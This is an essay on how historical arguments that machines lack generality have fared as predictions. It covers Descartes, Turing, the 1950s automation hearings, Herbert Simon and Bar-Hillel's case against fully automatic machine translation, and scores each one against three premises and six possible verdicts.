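# How arguments that machines lack generality have aged as predictions

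## What is an argument from lack of generality, and how can it be scored?

A generality argument is an argument that machines will not do some task or job because they lack generality, the ability to handle many different tasks and unforeseen situations without being rebuilt for each one. A task is one piece of work, and a job is the bundle of tasks, responsibilities and relations that one worker holds. Older writers called parts of this ability flexibility, versatility or common sense. Common sense here means the everyday knowledge of objects, people and situations that adults share and rarely state. Economists, philosophers, engineers and officials have made generality arguments since the first debates on automation after the Second World War, often to reassure people about their work. These arguments are predictions because they concern what machines will or won't do later, and many are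 now old enough to check.

The earliest clear version of the argument is in René Descartes's *Discourse on the Method* (1637). Descartes could readily imagine a machine in human form that utters words when touched, such as a question when touched in one place and a cry of pain when touched in another. But he could not conceive of a machine that put words together into a sensible reply to whatever people said to it, as even the dullest person can. He thought machines might equal or beat us at some things but would still fail at others. Reason, he argued, is "a universal instrument which can be used in all kinds of situations", while a machine's parts need a special arrangement for each action, and no machine could contain enough parts for everything that happens in a life.

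Descartes called this last thing *moralement impossible*. Wheeler (2008), in *God's Machines*, takes the phrase to mean impossible for all practical purposes, a judgment as certain as the things nobody doubts in daily life but one that could still turn out false. Some scholars read it differently. If Wheeler is right, Descartes was making an empirical prediction about what anyone could build and leaving later science to test it. Three centuries later, Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, quoted the passage against digital computers.

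The argument has three premises:

- The gap premise: present machines lack the generality in question.
- The duration premise: they will go on lacking it for a stated or implied time.
- The requirement premise: nothing can do the task without that generality.

If all three are true, no machine will do the task within that time. An argument meant to reassure a worker needs all three. The gap premise alone establishes only that today's machines don't do her work, which she can see for herself. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) revives Descartes's argument for large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, on the ground that they often fail when the context or setting changes. That is a gap premise. Even if it is correct, it implies nothing about next year's models without a reason to expect the failures to last.

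The requirement premise is easy to overlook because it is nearly true by definition in Descartes's own case. The task he had in mind was acting sensibly in all the situations of life, which requires generality. He conceded that a machine might do some single tasks better than we do. So his argument, as written, doesn't show that any particular job is beyond machines. Anyone who wants to reassure a translator or a driver has to add that translation or driving needs the universal instrument, and that separate claim could well be wrong.

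People often assume the duration premise without arguing for it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) collected objections of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", where X might be showing as much diversity of behaviour as a man. People seldom gave any support for these objections. Turing guessed that they made them because they had seen thousands of machines, each good for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and concluded that machines have to be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French.

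Turing's counterexample was the digital computer, which can carry out any computing process if somebody writes the program for it. According to *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), he knew of Descartes's language test, and it played an important part in how he arrived at his own. The counterexample seriously weakened Descartes's argument because, as Wheeler points out, Descartes took a machine to be a collection of special-purpose parts. But it did not fully answer him, since a computer that needs a new program for each new task still has to be rebuilt, in a sense, in software. Turing also thought that a lack of variety in a machine's behaviour was just a lack of storage. That now looks too simple, because computers gained enormous amounts of storage over the following decades and stayed narrow. As late as 2008, Wheeler judged that nobody had met Descartes's challenge. Programs for general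 reasoning ran into the frame problem, which is the problem of finding the few stored items that matter in the current situation.

### The machines in question

The scope of a prediction is the set of machines it covers, such as those programmed with one method, all digital computers, or all machines. Scope matters because AI methods have changed, and a claim that is right about one method can be wrong about its successor.

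Until the 1980s the main approach was symbolic AI, in which people write explicit rules and symbols and the program applies them. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, recalls that these programs tended to fail on cases the programmer had not foreseen. Some researchers responded by building "expert systems", which covered subjects narrow enough that they could spell out everything relevant. Others tried to write out common sense itself, as in the Cyc project. Symbolic AI is fairly close to Descartes's picture, with rules in place of parts.

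Deep learning has been the main approach to AI since about 2012. Engineers train an artificial neural network, a mathematical function with many layers and a great many adjustable numbers, instead of writing the rules themselves. In the basic version, they repeatedly feed it examples, measure how far its output is from the right answer, and shift the numbers slightly to reduce the error. For some years, each network typically did one thing, such as labelling photographs or playing Go. In 2018, Geffner still found that learners of this kind lacked the flexibility and generality of programs that work from an explicit model of a problem.

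A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to continue it, then trained further to follow instructions and solve tasks. The same network can summarise a contract, write verse and debug a program without being rebuilt. In *Language and Thought*, Rothschild (2025) calls a system's reasoning domain-general when it can cover a wide range of subjects, such as number, place, or other people's aims, and combine them in one inference. He argues that models of the GPT-4 generation could already do this, and adds that few people in the mid-2010s guessed that anything like this was near.

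### From a text to a prediction

Few people who argue that machines lack generality state their premises and give a date. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) describes ways to extract testable predictions from looser material, including philosophy. It counts every falsifiable statement about future AI as a prediction. This includes claims that something is impossible, because people who believe such a claim expect a different future from people who don't.

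The scorers go by what the author wrote at the time and ignore later explanations, because people misremember their own forecasts in their own favour. In 1999, for instance, the inventor Ray Kurzweil published forecasts for 2009. The scorers remark that a correct statement from 1999 is much more impressive than a correct reinterpretation from 2008.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the part of the argument that facts could contradict, which is often smaller than it first seems. For example, Bruce Edmonds argued from a set of mathematical results that no intelligence outperforms all others in every circumstance, so there is no such thing as a universal intelligence. They point out that this excludes almost nothing, because it still allows a program that does better than any human in any situation a human will ever meet.

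Hidden assumptions need the same attention. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence (roughly, a true statement that a formal system can express but not prove). Armstrong and colleagues draw from this a weaker, testable claim: "Self-reference will be a problem with advanced AIs". They also find that Lucas's argument depends on an unstated assumption that a real program on a real computer is more like an ideal reasoner, which instantly knows everything its rules imply, than like a human. In a generality argument, the unstated assumption is very often the requirement premise. The author shows at length that machines lack common sense but takes it as obvious that the task requires it.

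A scorer can cheat by overstating or understating a claim. Armstrong and colleagues recall Schopenhauer's tricks for winning disputes, which include stretching an opponent's claim and shrinking one's own, and they ask instead for the most reasonable version that facts could refute. This is hard to do, and they probably don't always manage it. In John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, a man who knows no Chinese produces perfect Chinese replies by following written instructions. Searle concluded that a computer could behave exactly like a person and understand nothing, which puts no limit on what computers will do. Armstrong and colleagues still derive a prediction from this, that a team building AI from brain-like parts is more likely to succeed than one using ordinary programming. To do so, they have to assume that understanding is hard to simulate without having it.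 That assumption makes the prediction more theirs than Searle's, so it would be unfair to hold a failure against him. A reasonable limit is to add only assumptions that the author's own conclusion depends on.

The last thing to establish is the horizon, the date or period up to which the author meant the claim to hold. In Turing's imitation game, a questioner exchanges typed messages with hidden players and tries to tell the machine from the human. Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers with roughly a billion bits of storage would play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. Anyone could check this prediction in 2000, and it had failed. Most reassurances have no date, so the best clue to their horizon is the audience. A promise to workers in mid-career, for example, must hold for twenty or thirty years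 to be useful to them. It is also fair to allow some slack, as Armstrong and colleagues did when they had Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 graded and accepted whatever had come true by 2011. A claim that machines will never do something can be refuted by one success but can't be confirmed by waiting.

### The verdicts

Suppose that in 2000 the owner of a mail-order seed firm tells her order clerks that no computer will take over the job of reading customers' letters in the next twenty-five years, because customers write all sorts of things and working out what they want takes common sense. The task is turning a letter into a list of seeds to send. The horizon is 2025, and the scope is all computers. Her prediction could turn out in any of six ways.

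| Verdict | When it applies | The seed firm |
|---|---|---|
| Held for the stated reason | No machine did the task by the horizon, and lack of generality was the obstacle | Clerks still read the letters in 2025. The firm tried several programs, and all of them stumbled on lines like "same as last year, but the dog dug up the beans" |
| Held for another reason | No machine did the task, but the obstacle was something else | Clerks still read the letters because an insurer demands a human signature on each order. In trials, a program coped perfectly well |
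| Failed: done without generality | A machine did the task and was as narrow as ever | From 2006 customers tick boxes on a printed form, and a simple scanner reads the ticks |
| Failed: machines became more general | A machine did the task by means of the ability that its predecessors lacked | In 2024 the firm hands the letters to a large language model that nobody built for seeds, and the orders come out right |
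| Not yet due | The horizon lies ahead and no machine has done the task | A scorer visits in 2015 and finds the clerks at work |
| Too vague to score | The words fix no task, or no event would count against them | The owner said only that a machine would never truly know her customers |

The two kinds of failure refute different premises. The tick-box scanner refutes the requirement premise, but the owner was still right that computers lacked common sense in 2000, and the scanner lacks it too. If the language model takes over, she was right that the letters required common sense but wrong about how long computers would lack it. Telling these failures apart requires finding out how the machine did the task, as well as whether it did.

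The scanner case is open to an objection. Nobody automated the reading of letters, the owner might reply; the firm got rid of the letters. On the narrowest reading of her words she has a point. But the clerks wanted to know whether the firm would go on needing them to take orders, and it didn't. A scorer has to settle what the task is before looking at the outcome, or the definition will drift towards whichever answer the scorer prefers. Mixed outcomes need splitting: if a program handles nineteen letters in twenty and one clerk deals with the rest, the prediction failed for most of the work and held for the remainder. (Forecasts that come with probabilities call for further scoring rules.)

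We can score Descartes's own claim in the same way. He specifies a task (replying sensibly to whatever anyone says) and a standard (the dullest person), but no date. The claim's scope depends on what counts as a machine. If a machine must have a separate part for each action, language models fall outside the claim and it stands, but it rules out very little. On Wheeler's reading, Descartes thought another type of machine was conceivable and bet against it, so the claim also covers language models. On that reading, the claim has failed for conversation, because machines became more general. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, count these models among the first artefacts that can produce long, new and fitting text across a wide range of subjects. They also warn that such text may be poor evidence of a mind, and Descartes did treat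 apt speech as the mark of thought. But his prediction about what machines would do can be scored without settling whether they think. His wider claim, about acting in all the situations of life, is still open.

Even careful scorers disagree, and some scorers have an interest in the result. Armstrong and colleagues broke Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and gave them to nine volunteers in random order. The volunteers returned 531 assessments, judging the statement "true" or "weakly true" in 42 per cent of them and impossible to classify in 11 per cent. Reviews that Kurzweil himself commissioned gave him 102 right out of 108, and 127 out of 147 in another count.

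## What did the postwar automation debate expect machines to leave to people?

"Automation" was a new word in the early 1950s, with several meanings. Some people used it for machinery that passes a part from one operation to the next without a worker touching it. Others meant feedback, where a sensor measures the product and a machine earlier in the line uses the measurement to correct for problems such as a worn tool. The word also covered electronic computers. People worried that machines would soon run other machines, with few workers left in between. The magazine Computers and Automation (1955) devoted much of its May issue to how a man should earn his living if a machine takes his job. It reprinted a report by the car workers' union and a newspaper article about a "Fantastic Robot Era".

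That October a subcommittee of the US Congress held nine days of hearings on automation, with more than twenty witnesses, including union leaders, manufacturers, engineers and economists. The Joint Committee on the Economic Report published the subcommittee's conclusions in November in *Automation and Technological Change* (1955). They include a list of people whom automation would leave largely unaffected.

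### The subcommittee's list

The members thought automation might go beyond anything they could then imagine, but expected it to directly involve only a small part of the labour force. They thought large numbers of people in the professions and services would not be "significantly affected by added automation, however it may be defined". They expected much the same for trade, finance, entertainment and government, and named purchasing agents, shipping clerks, salesmen, actors and bus drivers.

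The subcommittee gave no reason, and it never argued that machines were too inflexible to drive a bus or buy a firm's supplies. It used the word "flexibility" only for the temperament of American industry and the way small firms adapt. Its remarks on small business come closest to an argument that machines lacked something. Automatic machinery paid off when a firm made large numbers of more or less standardised goods, so smaller plants would have to standardise their products and lengthen their production runs. This implies that the machines of 1955 handled variety poorly, but the subcommittee drew no conclusion from it about bus drivers. It also noted testimony that smaller and cheaper versions of the machines were on the way.

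A more likely explanation for the list is that the members pictured automation in factories, and these people worked elsewhere. But that also fits badly with other parts of the same document. The subcommittee had studied office work and data processing as one of its six cases, and it expected computers to take over the control of airline and railway reservations, which is service work.

The claim was very broad, since the members counted as automation every new automatic or electronic process, along with rapid technical progress in general, "however it may be defined". They set no time horizon for it, but elsewhere they wrote of policy looking three to five years ahead or longer, and of the working week over the next decade. They also worried that middle-aged workers' skills might become obsolete overnight. A horizon between 1965 and 1980 seems fair.

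The subcommittee was optimistic about the economy as a whole because it expected automation to create new work. Electronics firms were hiring. For every worker in a television factory there were "countless local television repairmen", and the car industry also created work for garage mechanics, salesmen and service-station operators. The members found these scattered service jobs a far more persuasive reason for optimism than jobs making the new machines, because they expected the newest industries to be, almost inevitably, highly automated as they developed.

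### Versatility as a reason

The Royal Bank of Canada argued in a public letter of about 1956 (its latest employment figures are for 1955) that no machine has "the human brain's versatility, sensitivity, or power of discrimination". The bank said that a machine answers the questions its built-in mechanism suits but does not think up its own. When making a choice, it does not consider how somebody handled the same problem far away and long ago. It also cannot combine stray bits of information into something new, such as a sonnet, a code of laws or an aeroplane.

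This was correct about machines in 1956. Unlike most reassurances, it also came with a reason for thinking it would stay correct. The bank argued that machines deal only in matter and energy, so looking for an advertising idea "amid the whirling electrons" was like looking for a ripple pattern on a stormy Atlantic. But the bank had just described the brain as an organ of about ten thousand million nerve cells, which are also matter and energy. If the argument worked, it would show that people can't have advertising ideas either. Elsewhere the bank was more cautious, writing that mental efficiency would remain the foundation of every other kind of efficiency "so far as we know".

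By 2026 large language models could write sonnets and advertising copy on request, and they were quite good at recalling how somebody handled a similar problem long ago. So the implied prediction failed because machines became more general, but that took almost seventy years. For anyone who read the letter in mid-career in 1956, the claim about versatility held until long after they retired.

The bank assumed that machines would take the routine and back-breaking jobs while people kept "operations requiring judgment and highly developed skills". This would have been of limited use to a worker, because the bank didn't list those operations and she had to decide for herself whether her job was one of them.

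The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues had been more specific in a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control for the US National Research Council. To help decide which duties of a control system should go to people and which to equipment, they drew up two lists that engineers still call the Fitts list. They judged that people were better at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising and using flexible procedures, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. They judged that machines were better at responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and reasoning deductively, and doing many things at once.

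Fitts and his colleagues listed the abilities in which people surpassed "present-day machines", so later machines could not refute their claim. Engineers who kept using the list for decades added the assumption that those gaps would last. Parts of the list soon became outdated. Computers came to hold more information for longer than any person, but they took much longer to become good at finding the relevant piece, which Fitts had rightly treated as part of the same ability. The list also included inductive reasoning, and engineers now train neural networks to do this in the sense of drawing general patterns from examples.

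Other writers of the period agreed that people were versatile but denied that it mattered. Dissent's *The CIO Faces Automation* opens with a passage by Philip Marvin from an April 1954 trade journal. Marvin wrote that "creative talents can't be automatized", but added that manufacturing doesn't call for any, and that a worker who acts on his creative ability instead of following instructions is a nuisance. History of Information's *Human Versus Machine Intelligence and Communication* reproduces a similar passage from a 1959 book, which argues that people are unsuitable for most industry because they get bored, wander off the task, forget, and improvise when nobody wants them to. In the author's view, the only excuse for giving them civilisation's repetitive work was that nothing more efficient existed.

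Marvin accepted that machines lacked people's versatility, and apparently that they would continue to lack it for a long time, but he denied that jobs necessarily required it. This last point mattered most to assembly-line workers, because their employers had spent years arranging the work so that it didn't need their versatility.

According to Time's *The Brain Builders*, businessmen expected computers to run any plant whose work could be reduced to a "preset, repetitive system". A writer for FEE, the Foundation for Economic Education, called the talk of wholly automatic factories silly in May 1955, telling readers that there were no such factories and never would be, "either in my time or yours". That prediction had an unusually clear time limit, and a younger reader could have lived to see it tested. Since about 2001, the Japanese company Fanuc has run plants in which robots build other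 robots for weeks with nobody on the floor. People still maintain the machines and plan the production, so a defender could say that these factories are not wholly automatic. But they are certainly close to what the writer ruled out, and their robots are narrow machines doing preset work.

The limits of 1955 were already shifting by 1962, when the labour economist Charles Killingsworth described automation as becoming more flexible in *Industrial Relations and Automation* (Killingsworth, 1962). He studied how work rules and union contracts affected the spread of machines, and found that automation had gone furthest where employers could easily reassign duties from one job to another. Elsewhere, rigid divisions between jobs had slowed it, sometimes after bitter disputes. Some people in those years kept work because of a contract, and anyone scoring predictions only by whether workers still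 had their jobs could easily credit the workers' versatility instead.

### The alarm, and the official answer

The best-known pessimist of 1955 was Walter Reuther, president of the Congress of Industrial Organizations, one of the two big American union federations. Time's *The Full Measure* reports his warning to the Joint Committee that electronic controls would one day operate "entire plants, offices or departments", and that without planning the country would drift into mass unemployment. His example was an automatic line for engine blocks that needed 41 workers for a job that had once taken 117.

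The line in this example displaced 76 people even though it could make only engine blocks. Pointing out that it lacked common sense would not have reassured Reuther's members. The relevant reply is that demand for engines could grow. Each remaining worker turned out about 2.9 times as many blocks as before (117 divided by 41), so the plant would have needed 117 workers again if cheaper engines had led people to buy 2.9 times as many. If sales had only doubled, it would have needed 82.

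Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of US Steel, gave a similar reply. Telephone companies had been replacing manual switchboards with dial equipment for years, but according to figures he gave in Time, the number of operators rose by 159,000, or 79 per cent, between 1940 and 1950. RBC used the same example and also described a department where thirty young women had done calculations by hand. After a computer arrived, twenty of them continued that work, and the firm hired forty women as programmers and fifty men to analyse problems and run the night shifts.

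The alarm returned in the early 1960s, when unemployment stayed above 5 per cent for several years. In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", the group's word for computers joined to self-regulating machines. The group argued that cybernation gave the country almost unlimited productive capacity and needed less and less human labour. They concluded that wages could no longer be the main way of distributing goods, and that the government should guarantee everyone an income as a right.

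In July 1964, the secretaries of commerce and labor testified about a proposed national commission on automation at the U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Employment and Manpower's *Nation's Manpower Revolution* (1964) hearings. Congress created the commission later that summer. In *Testimony Before the Commission on Manpower, Automation and Technology* (1965), Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, explained that even a manager can't tell what automation has done to his own firm's workforce. To find out, he would have to run the firm again with everything the same except the machines.

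The commission reported in February 1966 that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". It accepted that productivity was growing faster than before the war, at roughly 3 per cent a year instead of 2, but it blamed the unemployment on spending that had grown too slowly to keep up. If output per hour grows by 3 per cent a year and the labour force by 1.5 per cent, people and governments have to buy about 4.5 per cent more each year to keep unemployment level. With a tax cut in 1964 and then the Vietnam War, they bought more than that. Unemployment fell below 4 per cent in 1966 and was around 3.5 per cent by 1969.

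*The Triple Revolution* was wrong about the following decade, and the commission was right. The commission's and Fairless's arguments had little to do with the limits of machines, but both depended on machines having some limit. Extra spending creates jobs only if the extra output needs people. If machines could do new work as cheaply as they did the old, more demand would simply mean more machines. The congressional subcommittee had seen part of this problem in 1955, when it warned against relying on jobs in new industries that would themselves be highly automated. In the 1960s anyone could safely ignore the problem, because each machine did one kind of thing and a new kind of work therefore started out as work for people. The economists' reassurance assumed that machines lacked generality, but nobody had much reason to state this while it was obviously true.

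### Herbert Simon and comparative advantage

Herbert Simon, a political scientist and economist who had helped to write some of the first AI programs, did not take the premise for granted. In 1960 he published an essay asking whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. On the technical side he was extremely bold. Well before 1985, he forecast, machines would be able to take over any human function in an organisation. In a book of 1965 he put it as "any work that a man can do", within twenty years. (His more famous predictions, about chess and mathematics, date from 1957.)

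Simon still expected people to have plenty to do. In a passage that *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) takes as its starting point, he noted that engines had already replaced people as a source of power, and that machines had taken over many simple, repetitive tasks that use the eyes, brain and hands. He thought people had kept their greatest comparative advantage in using the brain as a "flexible general-purpose problem-solving device", in using the senses and hands flexibly, and in using the legs to carry the brain, senses and hands over rough or smooth ground to wherever they were needed.

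The economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage implies that work should go to whoever is relatively better at it, even if somebody else is better at everything. Suppose a freight office has one machine, ten clerks, and two kinds of work: checking waybills and tracing lost parcels.

| | Waybills checked per hour | Or parcels traced per hour | Waybills given up for each parcel traced |
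|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 600 | 12 | 50 |
| One clerk | 30 | 6 | 5 |

The machine is twenty times as fast as a clerk at checking waybills and twice as fast at tracing parcels. If sixty parcels go missing every hour and the ten clerks trace them all, the machine can check 600 waybills in that hour. If the machine traces parcels instead, it finds twelve, eight clerks find the other forty-eight, and the other two clerks check sixty waybills. The office finds the same number of parcels but checks only a tenth as many waybills. So the clerks should trace the parcels, even though the machine is faster at that too.

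Unlike the bank's reassurance, this one allows for machines that can do everything, so it doesn't assume that their limits will last. It depends instead on machine time being scarce. Suppose the office can rent as many machines as it likes for $40 an hour each. A clerk traces six parcels in an hour, which a machine does in half an hour, so the office won't pay her more than $20 an hour. If the rent drops to $4, it won't pay her more than $2, which she can't live on, even though her comparative advantage in tracing parcels hasn't changed.

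Langlois judged in 2002 that the predictions in Simon's essay "hold up remarkably well". That is fair for the pattern of work. Simon expected clerical departments to be heavily automated by 1985 and a larger share of people to work face to face with others, and both things happened. But his technical forecast was wrong. The computers of 1985 could not do every job a man could do, and they were very poor at most of what Simon had listed as human strengths. In the freight office example, firms kept their clerks on lost parcels because the machine could not trace any. Simon was right about which jobs people would have in 1985, but the reason was closer to the bank's argument than to his own. His argument that people would still have an advantage in something even if machines could do everything was not tested.

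Langlois offered another reason to expect narrow machines, one that doesn't depend on AI being hard. It starts from the division of labour, which makes work suitable for machines. Adam Smith had explained how manufacturers split a craft into small steps. Each worker then repeats one step all day, and people can build a machine for a task that never varies. Charles Babbage saw that this applies to thinking as well. He described how the French mathematician Prony came across Smith's *Wealth of Nations* and realised that he could produce tables of logarithms by dividing up the labour. Babbage suggested that a machine might take over some intellectual work of this kind.

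Engineers who build a machine to take over people's work usually redesign the process around what machines can handle, rather than copy the old division of labour. Langlois points out that a carpenter still builds a house with tools that extend his own skill, while a machine makes the plywood. As markets grow, such redesign becomes profitable more often. Machines increasingly do the tasks with a well-defined structure, and people move into those for which evolution equipped them, from judgment in ambiguous situations to seeing and walking. He thinks that even if somebody could build a general machine, it would still make economic sense to build specialized "idiots-savants".

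The first half of this has aged well, and it explains much of what happened to factory work. The claim about idiots-savants has not, at least for office work, because it assumed that a special machine for each task would be cheaper. Large language models made the general machine cheaper. Training one costs a great deal, but only once, and its owner can spread the cost over many kinds of office work, so developers now have strong economic reasons to build general machines. Of the abilities on Simon's list, machines are now strong competition for people in flexible problem-solving, while human hands, and human legs on rough ground, have kept their advantage for much longer.

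### What became of the jobs

Most of the occupations the subcommittee named in 1955 still existed seventy years later, including purchasing agents, salesmen and actors. The 1950 census counted roughly 150,000 bus drivers, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted more than 500,000 in 2023. The number of shipping clerks rose from a little under 300,000 to more than 800,000, although the later category is broader. Total American employment grew slightly less than threefold in that time.

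The prediction held for bus drivers, very probably because machines lacked generality, since none could cope with a city street until long after any reasonable horizon for the prediction. The subcommittee gets little credit for that reason because it didn't offer one. Actors' work held for a different reason, which is that audiences mostly wanted to watch human beings. Film and television had already let one performance reach millions of people, but no machine did any of the acting.

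The prediction did badly for trade, finance and government as whole sectors. They employed enormous numbers of typists, file clerks and bookkeepers, and computers took over most of that work. Airline reservations were automated, as the subcommittee had expected. By 1964 American Airlines was running its bookings through Sabre, a computer system built with IBM, and decades later passengers began to make their own bookings online. None of these programs had any understanding of travel or business. The subcommittee hoped that people in professional and service work would get "improved tools and instruments". If these systems count as improved tools, almost any change would, and the claim that automation would not significantly affect these workers becomes too vague to score.

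Counting the occupations that have vanished gives a much more optimistic picture. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) cites the economist James Bessen, who followed the occupations in the 1950 census through to 2010 and found that automation had eliminated only the lift operator. The subcommittee had mentioned electronically controlled lifts in passing. Bessen argues that completely automating a job must reduce employment, while partly automating it can increase employment. When power looms made weavers more productive, cloth became cheaper, people bought more of it, and the mills hired more workers.

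Telephone operators fit this explanation well at first. Dial equipment let callers connect their own local calls, but operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and anything unusual. The number of calls grew so quickly that the companies needed more operators. The figures from Time imply that there were about 200,000 operators in 1940 and 360,000 in 1950, and by 1970 there were over 400,000. For about fifteen years after 1956, the reassurance in the bank's letter seemed correct.

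The remaining parts of the telephone operator's job were then automated too. Direct dialling, introduced in 1951, spread to most long-distance calls, so customers connected those calls themselves. In 1992 AT&T began using a speech recogniser for calls that still needed help, such as collect calls, which the recipient pays for. It recognised five words or phrases, including "collect" and "operator", and ignored anything else the caller said. By the early 2020s the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only a few thousand telephone operators in the United States, plus tens of thousands of switchboard operators in hospitals, hotels and offices. Because some operators remain, a count of eliminated occupations still leaves them out.

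## Did machine translation need knowledge of the world?

The US government began funding machine translation, the use of computers to translate between human languages, in the 1950s, mostly to read Soviet science. In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated simple Russian sentences about topics such as crude oil and dynamite, and many researchers came to believe that a working system was close. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel disagreed. He had started working on machine translation at MIT in 1951, and a year later he was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on it. By the end of 1958 he counted the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time researchers. He thought many of them were pursuing an unrealistic goal, and his argument against them was much more exact than any in the automation debate.

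### The box and the pen

*A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) argued against the goal of fully automatic translation as good as a qualified translator's. Its example came from a children's story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play, and most languages have different words for the two. Any reader who knows English picks the playpen without noticing the ambiguity.

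Grammar can't show which sense of "pen" is meant, because both are nouns, and a dictionary only lists them. The usual proposal was to look at the neighbouring words. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research, had suggested that seeing enough words on either side of an ambiguous word makes its meaning clear. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only for intelligent readers, for whom the author was writing. A program that relies on neighbouring words might correctly choose the French *plume* for "pen" in "The pen was in the inkstand", but it would then wrongly choose *plume* in "The inkstand was in the pen" too.

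The program lacks the reader's knowledge of relative sizes. A toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen. Macklovitch (1995) points out that this knowledge helps only if the reader also reasons that an object must be smaller than whatever contains it.

When colleagues heard the argument, they always asked why they couldn't just give the machine this knowledge. Bar-Hillel answered that each new sentence would need a different fact, so the machine would need "a universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". He thought the number of facts a person knows is in a sense infinite. Somebody who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them all, and no one had a serious proposal for making a machine draw the same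 inferences when a person would.

The point about infinity is weaker than it looks. If people infer endless facts from a finite memory, a machine might do so too. The chair example shows only that a list is the wrong way to store the knowledge. The remaining premise is that nobody in 1960 knew how to build the right way to store it, which was true but is a gap premise.

### How much of translation needs it?

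The requirement premise is that nothing can translate well without knowledge of the world. The pen sentence is one example that supports this, but Bar-Hillel admitted he had no idea how common such sentences were. A whole scientific article might contain none. But he argued that as long as they turned up sometimes, a machine would need a human post-editor to match a human translator.

Bar-Hillel's conclusion doesn't follow from the standard he set. His argument was an appendix to *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), a survey in which he measured machines against the average qualified translator and allowed that translators make mistakes too. If a translator gets four sentences in a thousand wrong, and a program that knows nothing about the world gets three wrong, including two like the one about the pen, the program is better on average even though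 it still mistakes the pen holding John's toy box for a fountain pen. Bar-Hillel also offered to find, within a week of one Georgetown group publishing its program, a sentence from a Russian chemical text that the program would get wrong. He would surely have won, but he would probably have won the same bet against most human translators too.

Whether machine translation needs knowledge of the world depends on the kind of text. From 1977 to 2001, a Canadian program called Météo translated public weather forecasts from English into French. It could do this without any knowledge of weather because forecasters use few words and few sentence patterns. The case for needing knowledge of the world looks much stronger for most other writing. Bar-Hillel gave the example of "slow neutrons and protons", where only a physicist can tell whether "slow" also applies to the protons.

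### How long the lack would last

Bar-Hillel's claim about how long machines would fall short grew stronger over nine years. In *Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1953) ruled out accurate, fully automatic translation only "in the near future". He said it would require storage for trillions of bits, programs that learn, or some of both, and in any case something far closer to a human being in "versatility" than machines would soon be.

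The 1960 survey calls the goal unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether", but elsewhere in it Bar-Hillel limits his doubts to machines that cannot learn in some sophisticated sense. Two years later he withdrew the exception. In *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote in the Times Literary Supplement that unaided machine translation would never approach the quality of qualified translators' work. That summer, in *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) declared translation by learning machines "still-born".

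He called induction "nothing but a magic word" and saw no point in trying to teach a computer grammar until somebody could give it the starting state of a newborn child. The best-known learning program of the time played checkers, but it learned only to rank strategies that its inventor had already given it, and it never had to discover the rules. Children master a grammar by the age of four or five, from what he estimated to be a few hundred thousand utterances, but he thought they could do so only because an inborn faculty for language had evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

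Mortimer Taube, a librarian with a doctorate in philosophy, reached a similar conclusion by another route in his 1961 book *Computers and Common Sense*. According to *Mortimer Taube's Critique of AI* (Bardi, 2024), he saw the promises of the early translation projects as part of a long history of scientists claiming too much. Taube held that people can automate an activity only after they have formalised it, that is, written it out as exact rules. Ordinary language is hard to formalise, and he thought that translators use intuition where they have no exact rules. His argument names a requirement for machine translation but gives no time frame. It also assumes that the people who build the machine must be able to state the rules of translation themselves, an assumption that later turned out to be decisive.

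### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC, for the government agencies funding the research. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defines machine translation as useful text produced without human editing. It concludes that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". In one test, readers of unedited machine translations of physics were 21 per cent slower than readers of a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Post-editing reduced these gaps to 11 and 13 per cent. But when the Georgetown project tried post-editing in 1962, it took slightly longer than ordinary translation and cost more.

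The committee printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article about space biology. One system translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets", and another translated "cells of different tissues" as "cages of different fabrics". These errors are poor evidence for Bar-Hillel's premise that translation requires knowledge of the world, because a specialist biology glossary would have fixed both. The systems of the 1960s were failing on easier problems than the one in his toy box example.

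Victor Yngve, who had taken over the MIT group from Bar-Hillel, told the committee that fully automatic translation would come some day but that it was "anybody's guess" when. He had written that machines faced a "semantic barrier" and would translate adequately only when they understood the text. He therefore accepted Bar-Hillel's premise about what translation required, but not his claim that fully automatic translation was "altogether" out of reach. ALPAC made only a short-term prediction, that anyone was very unlikely to get there quickly, and this was correct.

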